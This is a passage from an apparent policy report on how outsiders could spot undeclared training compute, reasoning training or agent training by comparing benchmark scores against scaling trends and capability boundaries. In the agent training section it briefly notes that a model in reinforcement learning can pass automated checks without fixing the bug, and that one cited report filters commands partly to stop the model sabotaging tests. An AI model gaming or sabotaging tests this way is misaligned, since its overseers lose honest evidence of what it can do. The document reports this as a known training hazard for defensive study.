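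The details of an experiment can also determine whether a trend appears. Lourie and colleagues compared two separate studies' results on the same ten tasks and found clearly different patterns on three of them. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose smoothly in one study and went up and down in the other, which used fewer answer choices. BoolQ seemed to have no trend in one study because the models' losses were too similar, but the trend was visible in the other, which had a wider range of models. The text used to measure loss also matters. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, measuring loss on computer code instead of web pages reversed which of two training datasets looked better.

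Hu and colleagues report better predictions, but they use much more information. They trained a small neural network on the histories of 144 training runs. For a new run, the network receives the model's benchmark scores from the first 20% of training, along with its predictions on individual tokens, and forecasts the remaining scores. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves based on loss. Hu and colleagues gave the curves the true future loss, which a real forecaster would also have to predict, so the gap would probably be wider in practice.

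About 90% of the improvement came from replacing the fixed curve with a network that takes earlier scores as input. A regulator with access to saved checkpoints could use this method, for example under the licensing scheme described earlier, but an outsider who has only the finished model could not.

The logistic curves are closer to what an outsider can use, but their error was about four times as high on new families of models as on repeat runs of familiar ones. A low average error can also be misleading. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the curves were off by 3.6 points on average, while always guessing the average score of the models used to fit them would have been off by 3.9. The models in the study had similar MMLU scores, so almost any sensible guess was close.

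It makes sense for an outsider to choose benchmarks before testing the suspect model, by plotting the reference models' scores and keeping only the benchmarks on which they follow a clear trend. An outsider who chooses afterwards may be tempted to keep whichever benchmarks produce the largest gap.

### An upper boundary instead of an average

Even if the outsider finds a good trend, about half of all honest models will score above a curve fitted through the middle of the reference models. Many reference models also score poorly for their compute because their developers used weak data or clumsy post-training. These models pull the curve down, so a competent, honest developer should expect its model to score above it.

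Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, instead estimate a capability boundary, which is the score that 98% of models stay below at each level of compute. They meant it to help developers work out what a given compute budget can achieve, but it also suits this problem well. If a model scores above the boundary, its developer has achieved a score that very few others managed with the same compute.

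The boundary has the form

q = y₀ + h × σ(a + bz)

where q is the boundary score, z is the base-10 logarithm of pre-training compute, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) is the standard S-shaped function. The curve starts at y₀ and rises by at most h. The constant b sets how steep it is and a sets where the rise happens. Zhang and colleagues don't allow b to be negative, so more compute never lowers the boundary.

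To place the curve near the top of the data, they penalise errors unevenly. A model that scores 10 points above the curve adds 0.98 × 10 to the total penalty, and one that scores 10 points below it adds only 0.02 × 10. Points above the curve therefore count 49 times as much, and the total penalty is lowest when roughly 2% of models are above it. (In practice they use a slightly smoothed version of this rule.)

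Zhang and colleagues reject using the highest score at each level of compute because the maximum tends to rise as people test more models, even if nobody's methods improve. The maximum also depends entirely on extreme cases. One model built on Llama-3.2-1B, named Benchmaxx, scored 83% on BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, while the next best model with the same base scored 36%. If the curve followed the maximum scores, 83% would count as normal for a model of that size. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause of the high score, but they note that other developers usually reproduce a real improvement, while an isolated spike can come from leaked questions or overfitting to the benchmark.

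The data include about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and 2,400 more that Zhang and colleagues tested in the same way. The newest models are from March 2026. Each model's compute is the pre-training compute of its base model, so a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B is assigned the same compute as Llama 3 8B. The boundary therefore already allows for ordinary post-training.

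These are the boundary scores at 10^24 FLOP:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary score |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70.0% |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 53.9% |
| GPQA | Very hard science questions | 42.4% |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps about short stories | 53.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional knowledge | 56.3% |

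To see whether the boundary stays valid, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted the boundary to one period and measured the share of models in the next period that stayed below it. The coverage error, which is the difference between that share and 98%, stayed within 2 percentage points on BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR.

This is a good result, but coverage error is measured in percentage points of models, not points on a test. If the error is −2, 4% of new models exceed the boundary instead of the intended 2%, so an outsider would flag twice as many honest models as intended. Compute also helps less than one might expect. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the coverage error was 2.2 points for the S-shaped boundary and 3.6 for a flat line that ignores compute.

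The 2% rate also applies only to models like those in the data, many of which are modified versions of a few popular open models. In the first quarter of 2025 alone, 197 of them used Llama 3 8B as their base. Leading companies' own models are not a random sample of this group, and would probably exceed the boundary more often even if the companies had declared everything.

The main drawback of a high boundary is that it misses many developers who use more compute than they declare. A developer with mediocre methods could use several times the declared compute and still produce a model that scores below the best models at the declared level. Lowering the boundary to 90% would catch more of these cases, but about one in ten honestly declared models would then exceed it.

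### How the boundary moves

Mathematics is the main exception to the boundary's stability. Zhang and colleagues intended 2% of new models to exceed the old boundary, but more did on MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval.

They fitted a separate model of how the boundary depends on parameter count and release date. Between the earliest and latest dates in the data, the boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of this rise may reflect extra compute, because developers can train a model of that size on more tokens than they used to.

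The difference between the two benchmarks probably has to do with post-training. Models with only pre-training already score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, but they score far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, where post-training closes much of the gap. A high MMLU-Pro score is therefore better evidence of extra pre-training compute than a high maths score is. Zhang and colleagues found that, among leading commercial models, GPQA Diamond scores rose clearly with compute but MATH Level 5 scores did not.

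Because the boundary moves, an outsider would have to keep refitting it to recent models, but this need not mean testing every model again. Zhang and colleagues' method for choosing which models to test produced nearly the same boundary with about 20% of the resources needed to test them all. For GPQA and MuSR, 5% was enough.

### A model above the boundary

Suppose a developer declares a model with 20 billion parameters and 8.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to 10^24 FLOP. The outsider tests the model with the same software and prompts as the leaderboard. The model scores 62% on MMLU-Pro, 5.7 points above the boundary, and 75% on MATH Level 5, 21.1 points above. Its other four scores are below their boundaries.

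The maths result is weaker evidence of hidden compute, even though it looks more dramatic. The maths boundary has moved quickly, so the outsider should first refit it using models released in the past few months. If the model still exceeds the boundary, the outsider would naturally ask about post-training and maths data.

The MMLU-Pro result is smaller and harder to dismiss. Suppose the MMLU-Pro curve reaches the model's score of 62% at 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The model then performs like one of the best models with three times its declared compute, and a developer with more typical methods would have needed even more compute to match it. The two ways of calculating compute normally agree within a factor of 2, so an honest counting error probably isn't the whole explanation.

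An honest model can still exceed a boundary by chance. If a regulator tested 200 honest models, about four (2%) would exceed the MMLU-Pro boundary. With six benchmarks, 11% would exceed at least one boundary if the results were independent. The real figure is probably lower, because models that do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on the others.

The outsider could reduce the risk by testing the model on other knowledge benchmarks with stable boundaries. If the model exceeded those boundaries too, the outsider could ask the developer for token counts and chip records for each training stage, and ask whether it had used a stronger model's outputs.

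## Adding the effects of better methods and post-training

A curve fitted to reference models predicts how a model will score for a given amount of compute if it is trained with the same methods. A developer that trains a model a year later has better data, better techniques and perhaps stronger models to learn from, so its model should score higher for the same compute. The outsider has to add this improvement to the prediction before calling any of the gain unexplained.

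### Effective compute over time

Effective compute (C × E) rises as methods improve, even if the declared compute C stays the same. If the efficiency E grows by a factor g every year, the expected score for a model trained t years after the reference date is

S = f(C × g^t)

where f is the fitted curve, as before. If g is 3, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP should perform like a reference model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year, and like one with 9 × 10^25 FLOP after two.

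The factor g has to cover only improvements in methods and data. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth of effective compute at about tenfold a year, the product of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms. The declared FLOP already reflect the hardware and the spending, so an outsider who used the tenfold rate would count both twice.

### Estimates of the yearly gain

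The best-known estimate is about threefold a year, from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and extended the loss formula so that each parameter and each training token counts for more as the years pass:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year a model appeared, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the yearly rates of improvement. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the formula and chose one that predicted held-out models well. In that version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, which is a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency per year. The 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to a gain of roughly two to six times a year, the range that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still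 cites. The estimate covers pre-training only.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* arrives at about sixfold a year. It takes its combined capability scores and assumes that

capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b

where k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, its authors used three families of Meta models (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), because the models within each family differ mainly in scale. The average k was 0.168. They then calculated b for models that set capability records, leaving out distilled ones, and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain in efficiency is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. With only 12 models behind k, the result is fragile. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4 times a year and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1 to 50.

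The highest of the three estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. It estimates catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, the author found the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through their compute over time. The median slope was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was close to 60-fold. The author's best guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

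### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference comes from what the studies measured. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, while the two later studies used benchmark scores, which also rise with post-training.

The later studies also followed different developers. A company catching up can use published methods and train its model on the outputs of the one it wants to match (distillation), while a company that sets a capability record has nobody to copy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tried to exclude distilled models and MIRI's study kept them, so MIRI's higher rate includes gains that the lower rate leaves out.

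MIRI's method is also sensitive to errors, because it always picks the model with the lowest estimated compute, which may be the one whose compute is most underestimated. The line for an index score of 45 implies a 30,000-fold gain per year, while the line for 50 implies a twofold gain. In the discussion under the full text of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suspected that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When the author removed both, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew that objection. Other objections remain. Later models may have more benchmark questions in their training data, and many of them reason at length before answering, which raises scores by using more compute for each answer rather than for training.

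Nearly all of these estimates also make the questionable assumption that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested this by training small models with old and new methods. At 10^15 FLOP, a modern transformer (the network design behind today's language models) was about 6 times as efficient as an LSTM, the design it replaced. At 3 × 10^16 FLOP it was 26 times as efficient. Extended to 10^23 FLOP, the trend gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, though Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that this extrapolates across five orders of magnitude.

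If the finding holds at large scale, some of the historical gain came from developers scaling up a few good designs, not from a steady supply of new ones. A developer that trains a transformer today with the same compute as last year's reference models would not repeat that part of the gain. The outsider would then expect too much of the model and might miss undeclared training. Better data works in the other direction, because a developer can improve its data without using more compute. Epoch AI argues in its article that data may account for most recent progress.

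Later estimates still differ. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a figure of 3.2 times a year, derived from the falling price of running open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites the whole range from 3 to 60. Epoch AI's article gives its author's guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and adds that the guess might change from day to day.

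### One year later, at 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a developer declares 10^25 FLOP for a model trained one year after the reference date. The partly invented GPQA Diamond trend from the first worked example gives 58% at 10^25 FLOP. The yearly gain changes that prediction as follows:

| Source of the yearly gain | Gain | Effective compute | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 1× | 10^25 FLOP | 58% |
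| Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 64% |
| Models that set records | 6× | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | 68% |
| Catch-up, median | 16× | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 73% |
| Catch-up, weighted average | 60× | 6 × 10^26 FLOP | 80% |

If the model scores 73%, the unexplained gain is 9 points at the lowest of these rates, 5 points at the sixfold rate and zero at the catch-up median. At the highest rate, the model scores 7 points lower than expected. By the Epoch AI author's best guess, the tenfold gap in effective compute in the first worked example equals one year of progress, so reference models that are a year out of date could produce the whole gap.

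An outsider can predict a score with less uncertainty by adding the yearly gain in capability directly, instead of converting it into compute first. Across the three Llama families, the yearly gains are equivalent to multiplying compute by 4, 5 and 20, but in capability they are 0.26, 0.30 and 0.40 units. (OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 differ by 0.56 units.) The compute figures vary more because capability rises slowly with compute in the Llama 3.1 family, so matching a modest improvement in methods takes a lot of compute. The statistical uncertainty in the capability gain is still wide, at roughly 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

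### Post-training as a multiple of compute

Researchers often express the effect of a single technique as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. To calculate it, they test a model with and without the technique, use a scaling curve to find how much training compute a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score, and divide that amount by the tested model's training compute.

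Davidson and colleagues introduced this measure for post-training in 2023. According to Epoch AI, they usually found gains of 5 to 30 times for individual techniques. An outsider can't simply multiply these gains. Three techniques that each give a gain of 5 times would give 125 times in combination only if their effects didn't overlap, and little is known about how they interact.

Reasoning training shows how large the effect can be. This training uses reinforcement learning, often with some fine-tuning, to teach a model to work through a problem at length before answering. In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Somala, Ho and Krier compare OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. Accuracy rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on MATH Level 5. They estimate that the reasoning training used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute.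 On the GPQA Diamond trend, 10% more pre-training compute would have added half a percentage point. OpenAI has published neither the compute share nor the link between the two models, so both are guesses. Some of the gain comes from o1 spending more compute on each answer.

The compute-equivalent gain in this case depends heavily on the curve:

- On the GPQA Diamond trend, a gain of 29 points is equivalent to about 260 times the compute.
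- On the general scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, o1-high is 0.51 units above GPT-4o, equivalent to about 21 times.
- A separate analysis of early reasoning models by Ho and Berg (2025), which Epoch AI lists, gives roughly 10 times on benchmarks such as GPQA and MATH.

The multiple is larger where the curve is flatter, so a compute-equivalent gain measured on one benchmark should not be used to predict results on another. The measured difference in capability is more useful. Half a unit is almost as much as the best models gained in a typical year (0.55 units), and well above what better methods alone add in a year at fixed compute (about 0.3). The prediction can therefore depend more on whether a declaration mentions reasoning training than on which yearly gain the outsider chooses.

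### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Ideally an outsider could predict the gain from the amount of reinforcement learning a developer declares. The main evidence that such gains are predictable comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). They fitted this curve:

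R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R is the share of problems the model solves after reinforcement learning with compute C.
- R₀ is the share it solved at the start.
- A is the ceiling that the score approaches with unlimited training.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain.
- B sets how steeply the score rises.

Suppose a model starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60% and B is 2. The model reaches 40% at C_mid, 52% at twice that compute, and nearly 60% at ten times, after which further training adds almost nothing.

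In their longest experiment, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000, and the rest of the run followed it closely. The prediction also held for a larger mixture-of-experts model, where they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000. In three repeat runs of the same recipe, the estimated ceiling varied by about 2 percentage points either way.

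The ceiling varies much more between recipes. In one set of experiments, computing the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. If a developer declared its compute accurately and described its method as reinforcement learning on maths, an outsider who didn't know this detail could still mispredict the ceiling by 9 points. Some recipes also led at first and fell behind later, so short trials don't reliably show which recipe is better.

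These tests used new problems of the same kind as the training problems, but an outsider needs to predict scores on other tests. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that harder in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base once on maths alone and once on maths and code. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The curves predicted scores well for maths and for the average across benchmarks, but much less reliably for coding and planning.

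They also compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler formula in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score. Both fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly, so nobody could have told from the early scores which would work. Afterwards, the model trained only on maths stayed closer to the simpler formula, while the one trained on maths and code levelled off, as the S-shaped curve predicts.

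Gains in one subject also don't reliably carry over to others. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tests one got better while the other got worse. If a developer declares maths training, we can therefore predict higher maths scores but little else. Khatri and colleagues leave training on agent tasks to future work.

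Even where the curves work, fitting them requires scores from early in the same training run, so only someone with saved checkpoints could use them. The amount of compute used for reinforcement learning is also uncertain. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Khatri and colleagues put it at 3.75% of pre-training compute, while Somala, Ho and Krier put it at 20%. The lower figure appears to be a ratio of chip hours, which may explain some of the difference.

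### Distillation and synthetic data

The clearest measured gain from distillation in this literature comes from DistilBERT, which was distilled from the early language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute, or about 33 times less. One small model from an earlier generation is too little evidence for a multiplier that an outsider could apply to a current model.

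Distillation also doesn't fit the idea of effective compute very well. Better methods should let a developer with the largest available budget surpass every existing model, whereas distillation reproduces existing capabilities with less compute and doesn't by itself take a student beyond its teacher. An outsider can therefore set a range for the student's score, from the ordinary prediction for its compute up to the teacher's score. For a student trained with 10^24 FLOP, the invented GPQA Diamond trend gives 46%. If the declared teacher scores 70%, any score between 46% and 70% is compatible with the declaration, so the test is very weak. A score above 70% would need another explanation, such as reinforcement learning after the distillation.

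Synthetic data raises the same difficulty. Microsoft used GPT-4o to generate synthetic data for Phi-4, which took compute equal to about 25% of the pre-training budget. Adding that 25% to the compute figure raises the expected GPQA Diamond score by only about one point. The benefit of the data comes mostly from GPT-4o's existing capabilities, which the compute figure does not account for.

### Predicting from compute, date and developer

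A researcher can estimate how much developers' recipes matter overall instead of adding up individual techniques. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used compute, release period and developer to predict the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. They predicted the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which keeps predicted scores between 0% and 100%. Ten times as much compute added 0.79 to this logarithm, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%.

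Between the first and last periods, progress shared by all developers had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute. The midpoints of those periods are about 19 months apart, so the gain was roughly 3.5 times a year. On MATH Level 5, the shared gain over the same time was equivalent to 11 times as much compute, so a single efficiency figure would not suit both benchmarks.

Differences between developers were larger. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Microsoft trained its Phi models heavily on synthetic data, so its figure probably includes a good deal of the compute of the models that generated that data. An outsider could use these factors to improve a prediction, but any hidden training of a company's earlier models would inflate its factor, just as false compute figures shift a reference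 curve.

Even after Mertens and colleagues accounted for compute, date and developer, models varied widely in how efficiently they used compute, which is the most discouraging result for an outsider. Among the major developers' models, one at the 90th percentile of efficiency performed as well as one at the 10th percentile would have with 41 times more compute. For a model with an expected score of 50%, that corresponds to a range of about 35% to 65%. On MATH Level 5 the factor was 186. Some of this variation comes from fine-tuning, specialisation and data, which a detailed declaration would describe, but nobody has shown how much of the variation such a declaration would account for.

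### What to include in the prediction

Any prediction should account for declared compute and release date. Using recent reference models is the best way to handle the date, because the choice of yearly gain then matters less. If the reference models are a year older than the new model, yearly gains of 3 and 60 times lead to predictions almost 16 points apart on GPQA Diamond, compared with 4 points if they are three months older. But few of the newest models have reliable public compute figures. Older estimates of the yearly gain may also be too low now, given the acceleration METR found at Anthropic.

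The prediction should also account for reasoning training, but through the choice of reference group rather than a multiplier, because nobody can yet turn a declared quantity of reinforcement learning into an expected score across a range of tests. If the developer declares reasoning training, the outsider should compare the model with other reasoning models and allow all of them a similar amount of compute per answer.

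The declaration can justify a wider range and an upper limit for distillation and synthetic data, but not a precise adjustment. Data quality is even harder to adjust for, because it may account for much of the yearly gain and developers rarely describe their data in enough detail to compare it.

Undeclared reasoning training is a more promising target for detection than a modest understatement of compute, because it can add about half a capability unit, while doubling the compute adds about 0.12. If a model scores like reasoning models of its size and date but its developer declares no reasoning training, the outsider could ask the developer specifically whether it used any.

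## How much agent training raises agent scores

An outsider can detect undeclared agent training only if it raises agent scores by more than scores vary among models whose developers declared their training honestly. Several research groups have published scores for open models before and after training them to fix software bugs. For models with around 30 billion parameters, the gains are mostly between 10 and 42 percentage points. Where the compute can be estimated, this training used at most a few per cent of the compute needed for pre-training.

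### What agent training consists of

To train an agent, a developer needs tasks, a place for the model to attempt them, and an automatic way to check success. In software, the task is usually to fix a bug in an existing program. The model works in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where it can run commands and edit files without affecting anything else. When it finishes, the program's tests show whether the bug is gone.

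The simplest method is to fine-tune a weaker model on a stronger model's successful attempts at the tasks. The developer records each command the stronger model gives and the computer's response, discards the failed attempts, and trains the weaker model to give the same commands in the same situations.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, show that training data for agents can be cheap to produce. They created about 50,000 tasks for $1,360, mostly by having software insert bugs into working programs. They then ran 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of the tasks, mainly with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 36% succeeded. They kept recordings of at most three successful attempts per task, so that easy tasks would not dominate, which left 5,016 for training. Each attempt was limited to $2, so the attempts cost less than $36,000 in total.

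This method is a form of distillation. A developer could truthfully describe it as training on synthetic data from a stronger model without revealing that the data consisted of agent tasks.

The other main method is reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a typical setup. The model has four tools for running commands, searching files, editing them and submitting its work. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if the changed program passes a selection of tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. In each training step, the model makes eight attempts at each of 64 tasks. The run lasted 200 steps, or about 100,000 attempts.

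A model can find a way to pass the automatic check without fixing the bug. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which describes a similar setup for a 14-billion-parameter model, recommends filtering the model's commands, partly to stop it from sabotaging the tests.

Developers can combine the two methods. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved models of different sizes that had already learned from recordings.

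### The usual test and its flaws

Most of these studies use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from 12 popular Python programs. As *SERA* (2026) explains, in each task the model receives a bug report from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and the program as it was before the fix. The model succeeds if the tests that used to fail now pass and no other test breaks. Human annotators checked that each task was solvable and that its tests were fair.

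Those checks missed many faulty tests. OpenAI, which had published the Verified set, audited 138 of its tasks that models often failed. The Decoder reported in 2026 that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

These flaws distort a before-and-after comparison less than a comparison between companies. The test has the same faults both times, and whatever the base model saw in pre-training could have helped it before the agent training as well as after. However, the added training must not include the bugs used in the test. The model in *What Broke & Why* trained on about 280 tasks from SWE-bench, so anyone testing it on SWE-bench would have to leave those tasks out.

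The set also covers a narrow kind of work. *Skywork-SWE* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human fix for an average task changes only 14 lines of code.

### Scores before and after

Pan, Wang and colleagues ran one of the clearest comparisons in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024). They tested three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder before and after fine-tuning each one on the same 491 recordings from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both tests used OpenHands, an open harness that gives a model a command line and a file editor. Zeng and colleagues did the same with the largest of the three models and 8,209 recordings.

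Two studies use Qwen3-30B-A3B, a newer mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) trained it on a large collection of tasks from real programs, and *SWE-Universe* (2026) used reinforcement learning. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, but its model wrote each fix in a single step instead of working through the task with tools.

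| Study | Base model | Training added | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 491 recordings | 1.8% | 10.6% |
| Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 491 recordings | 4.0% | 16.4% |
| Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 491 recordings | 7.0% | 20.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 5,016 recordings | 6.8% | 40.2% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 8,209 recordings | 6.4% | 38.0% |
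| Together AI | Qwen3-32B | Reinforcement learning, 4,500 tasks | 23% | 42.2% |
| *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Tasks from real programs | 22.0% | 64.0% |
| *SWE-Universe* | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Reinforcement learning | about 32% (other languages) | 42.0% (other languages) |
| Wei and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | Reinforcement learning, single-step fixes | 5.4% (repair only) | 34.8% (repair only) |

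The results from Pan, Zeng and Together AI are the clearest comparisons, because each group measured the same model on the same test before and after training. Yang and colleagues report a gain of 33.4 points, which implies a starting score of 6.8%. Pan and Zeng measured similar scores for the same base model, so the comparison is probably fair. All four groups kept the 12 SWE-bench programs out of their training data, so the gains carried over to programs not used in that training.

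The *SWE-Universe* result needs more caution. It comes from SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine other programming languages. The final score is the highest point on the training curve, and choosing the highest point tends to pick out a lucky result. The starting score is also surprisingly high for this model. If the model already had some agent training, the 10-point gain would measure only the effect of adding more.

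Chance explains very little of the larger gains. Pan and colleagues report margins of error of about 1 to 2 points for their scores on the 500 tasks, and even their smallest gain was 8.8 points.

All these comparisons depend on giving the model the same number of attempts. Together AI's model scored 42.2% with one attempt per task, but 59% when it made 16 attempts and other software chose among them. The 17-point gain is nearly as large as the gain from training, so an outsider who compared one developer's best-of-16 score with another's single-attempt score could mistake the difference for an effect of agent training.

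### What makes the gain larger or smaller

Training on more recordings raises scores, with diminishing returns. Yang and colleagues' model scored 28.2% after training on 500 recordings, a gain nearly two thirds as large as the one it made with 5,016. The smaller set came from weaker teachers, so part of the further gain may be due to better teachers rather than more recordings. Larger models also tend to benefit more. Pan's 7-billion-parameter model gained 8.8 points and the 32-billion one gained 13.6 from the same recordings, and *SWE-Dev* (2025) found a similar pattern.

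Some of the gain comes from learning to use the harness. Wei and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B the right files and asked only for a fix. Training raised the share of its answers in the required format from 12.2% to 95.6%. Among correctly formatted answers, 44% of the original model's fixes worked, compared with 36% of the trained model's. The original model may have managed the format mostly on easy bugs, so this does not show that training made its repairs worse. But much of the 29-point gain in working fixes came from producing more answers in the required format.

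Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a second copy of the model on worked examples. It followed the format as reliably as the version trained with reinforcement learning but scored 29.6%, about 5 points lower. That difference is better evidence of improved repair skill.

Basic agent failures can similarly hide a model's ability. Pan's 32-billion-parameter model repeated the same action at least three times in a row on 29.4% of tasks before training and 23.8% after. A developer could raise a model's agent score substantially by fixing only such failures, without making the model much better at programming.

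Agent training can also barely raise a model's score, or even lower it. Pan and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter model on its own successful attempts in a harness that guides the model through fixed steps. Its score on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 easier tasks, rose only from 19.0% to 19.7%. In OpenHands, adding the model's own recordings to the original 491 lowered its score from 15.3% to 8.7%.

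Together AI's reinforcement learning on two other sets of tasks brought little improvement, and none within 100 steps when the model had first learned from Claude's recordings. An outsider would miss training like this, which matters little if the aim is to find undeclared capability but a lot if the rules forbid the training itself.

### Why a compute check would miss it

We can estimate the compute for three of these experiments. Pan's recordings averaged about 19,000 tokens, for a total of 9.3 million. The formula 6 × N × D gives 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP for each pass through the data.

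Zeng and colleagues used eight Nvidia H800 chips for 12 hours, and Together AI used 64 H100 chips for six days. Both types of chip have a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, which sets an upper limit on the computation used in each case. The real figures would be lower, especially for reinforcement learning, where chips may wait while the tests run.

For comparison, suppose that pre-training took 10^24 FLOP, which is enough to train a 32-billion-parameter model on about 5 trillion tokens.

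| Study | Compute for agent training | Share of 10^24 FLOP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 32B model | 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP per pass | 0.0002% per pass | 13.6 points |
| Zeng and colleagues | at most 3.5 × 10^20 FLOP | at most 0.04% | 31.6 points |
| Together AI | at most 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | at most 3.3% | about 19 points |

Like the 2% stage in the earlier example, none of these amounts would stand out in an estimate of total compute. The figures for Pan and Zeng leave out the compute that the stronger models used to make the recordings, but that compute would normally appear in another company's records.

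Large developers may use far more compute on this stage than research groups do. But even a stage that used 20% of pre-training compute, the higher of the two estimates for DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, would change the total by less than the usual 1.4-fold difference between the parameter and hardware methods.

### Effects on other skills

Agent training would be harder to distinguish from better training in general if it raised every score equally. Wei and colleagues offer some evidence that it doesn't, although their single-step training is only a partial substitute for the real thing. They tested the original Llama model, the version trained with reinforcement learning and the fine-tuned version on tasks unrelated to fixing reported bugs:

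| Test | Original | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.5% | 86.8% | 85.3% |
| HumanEval+ (writing short functions) | 76.2% | 79.9% | 73.2% |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 61.9% | 75.5% | 75.1% |
| MATH, strict answer format | 63.2% | 73.7% | 54.0% |
| MATH, lenient answer format | 70.9% | 73.7% | 71.7% |

General knowledge hardly changed, while reasoning about code improved a lot. Reinforcement learning appears to have added more than 10 points in maths, but most of that gain disappears when the grader accepts answers in other formats. The fine-tuned version got worse at writing short functions, though its training data also included general coding and conversation.

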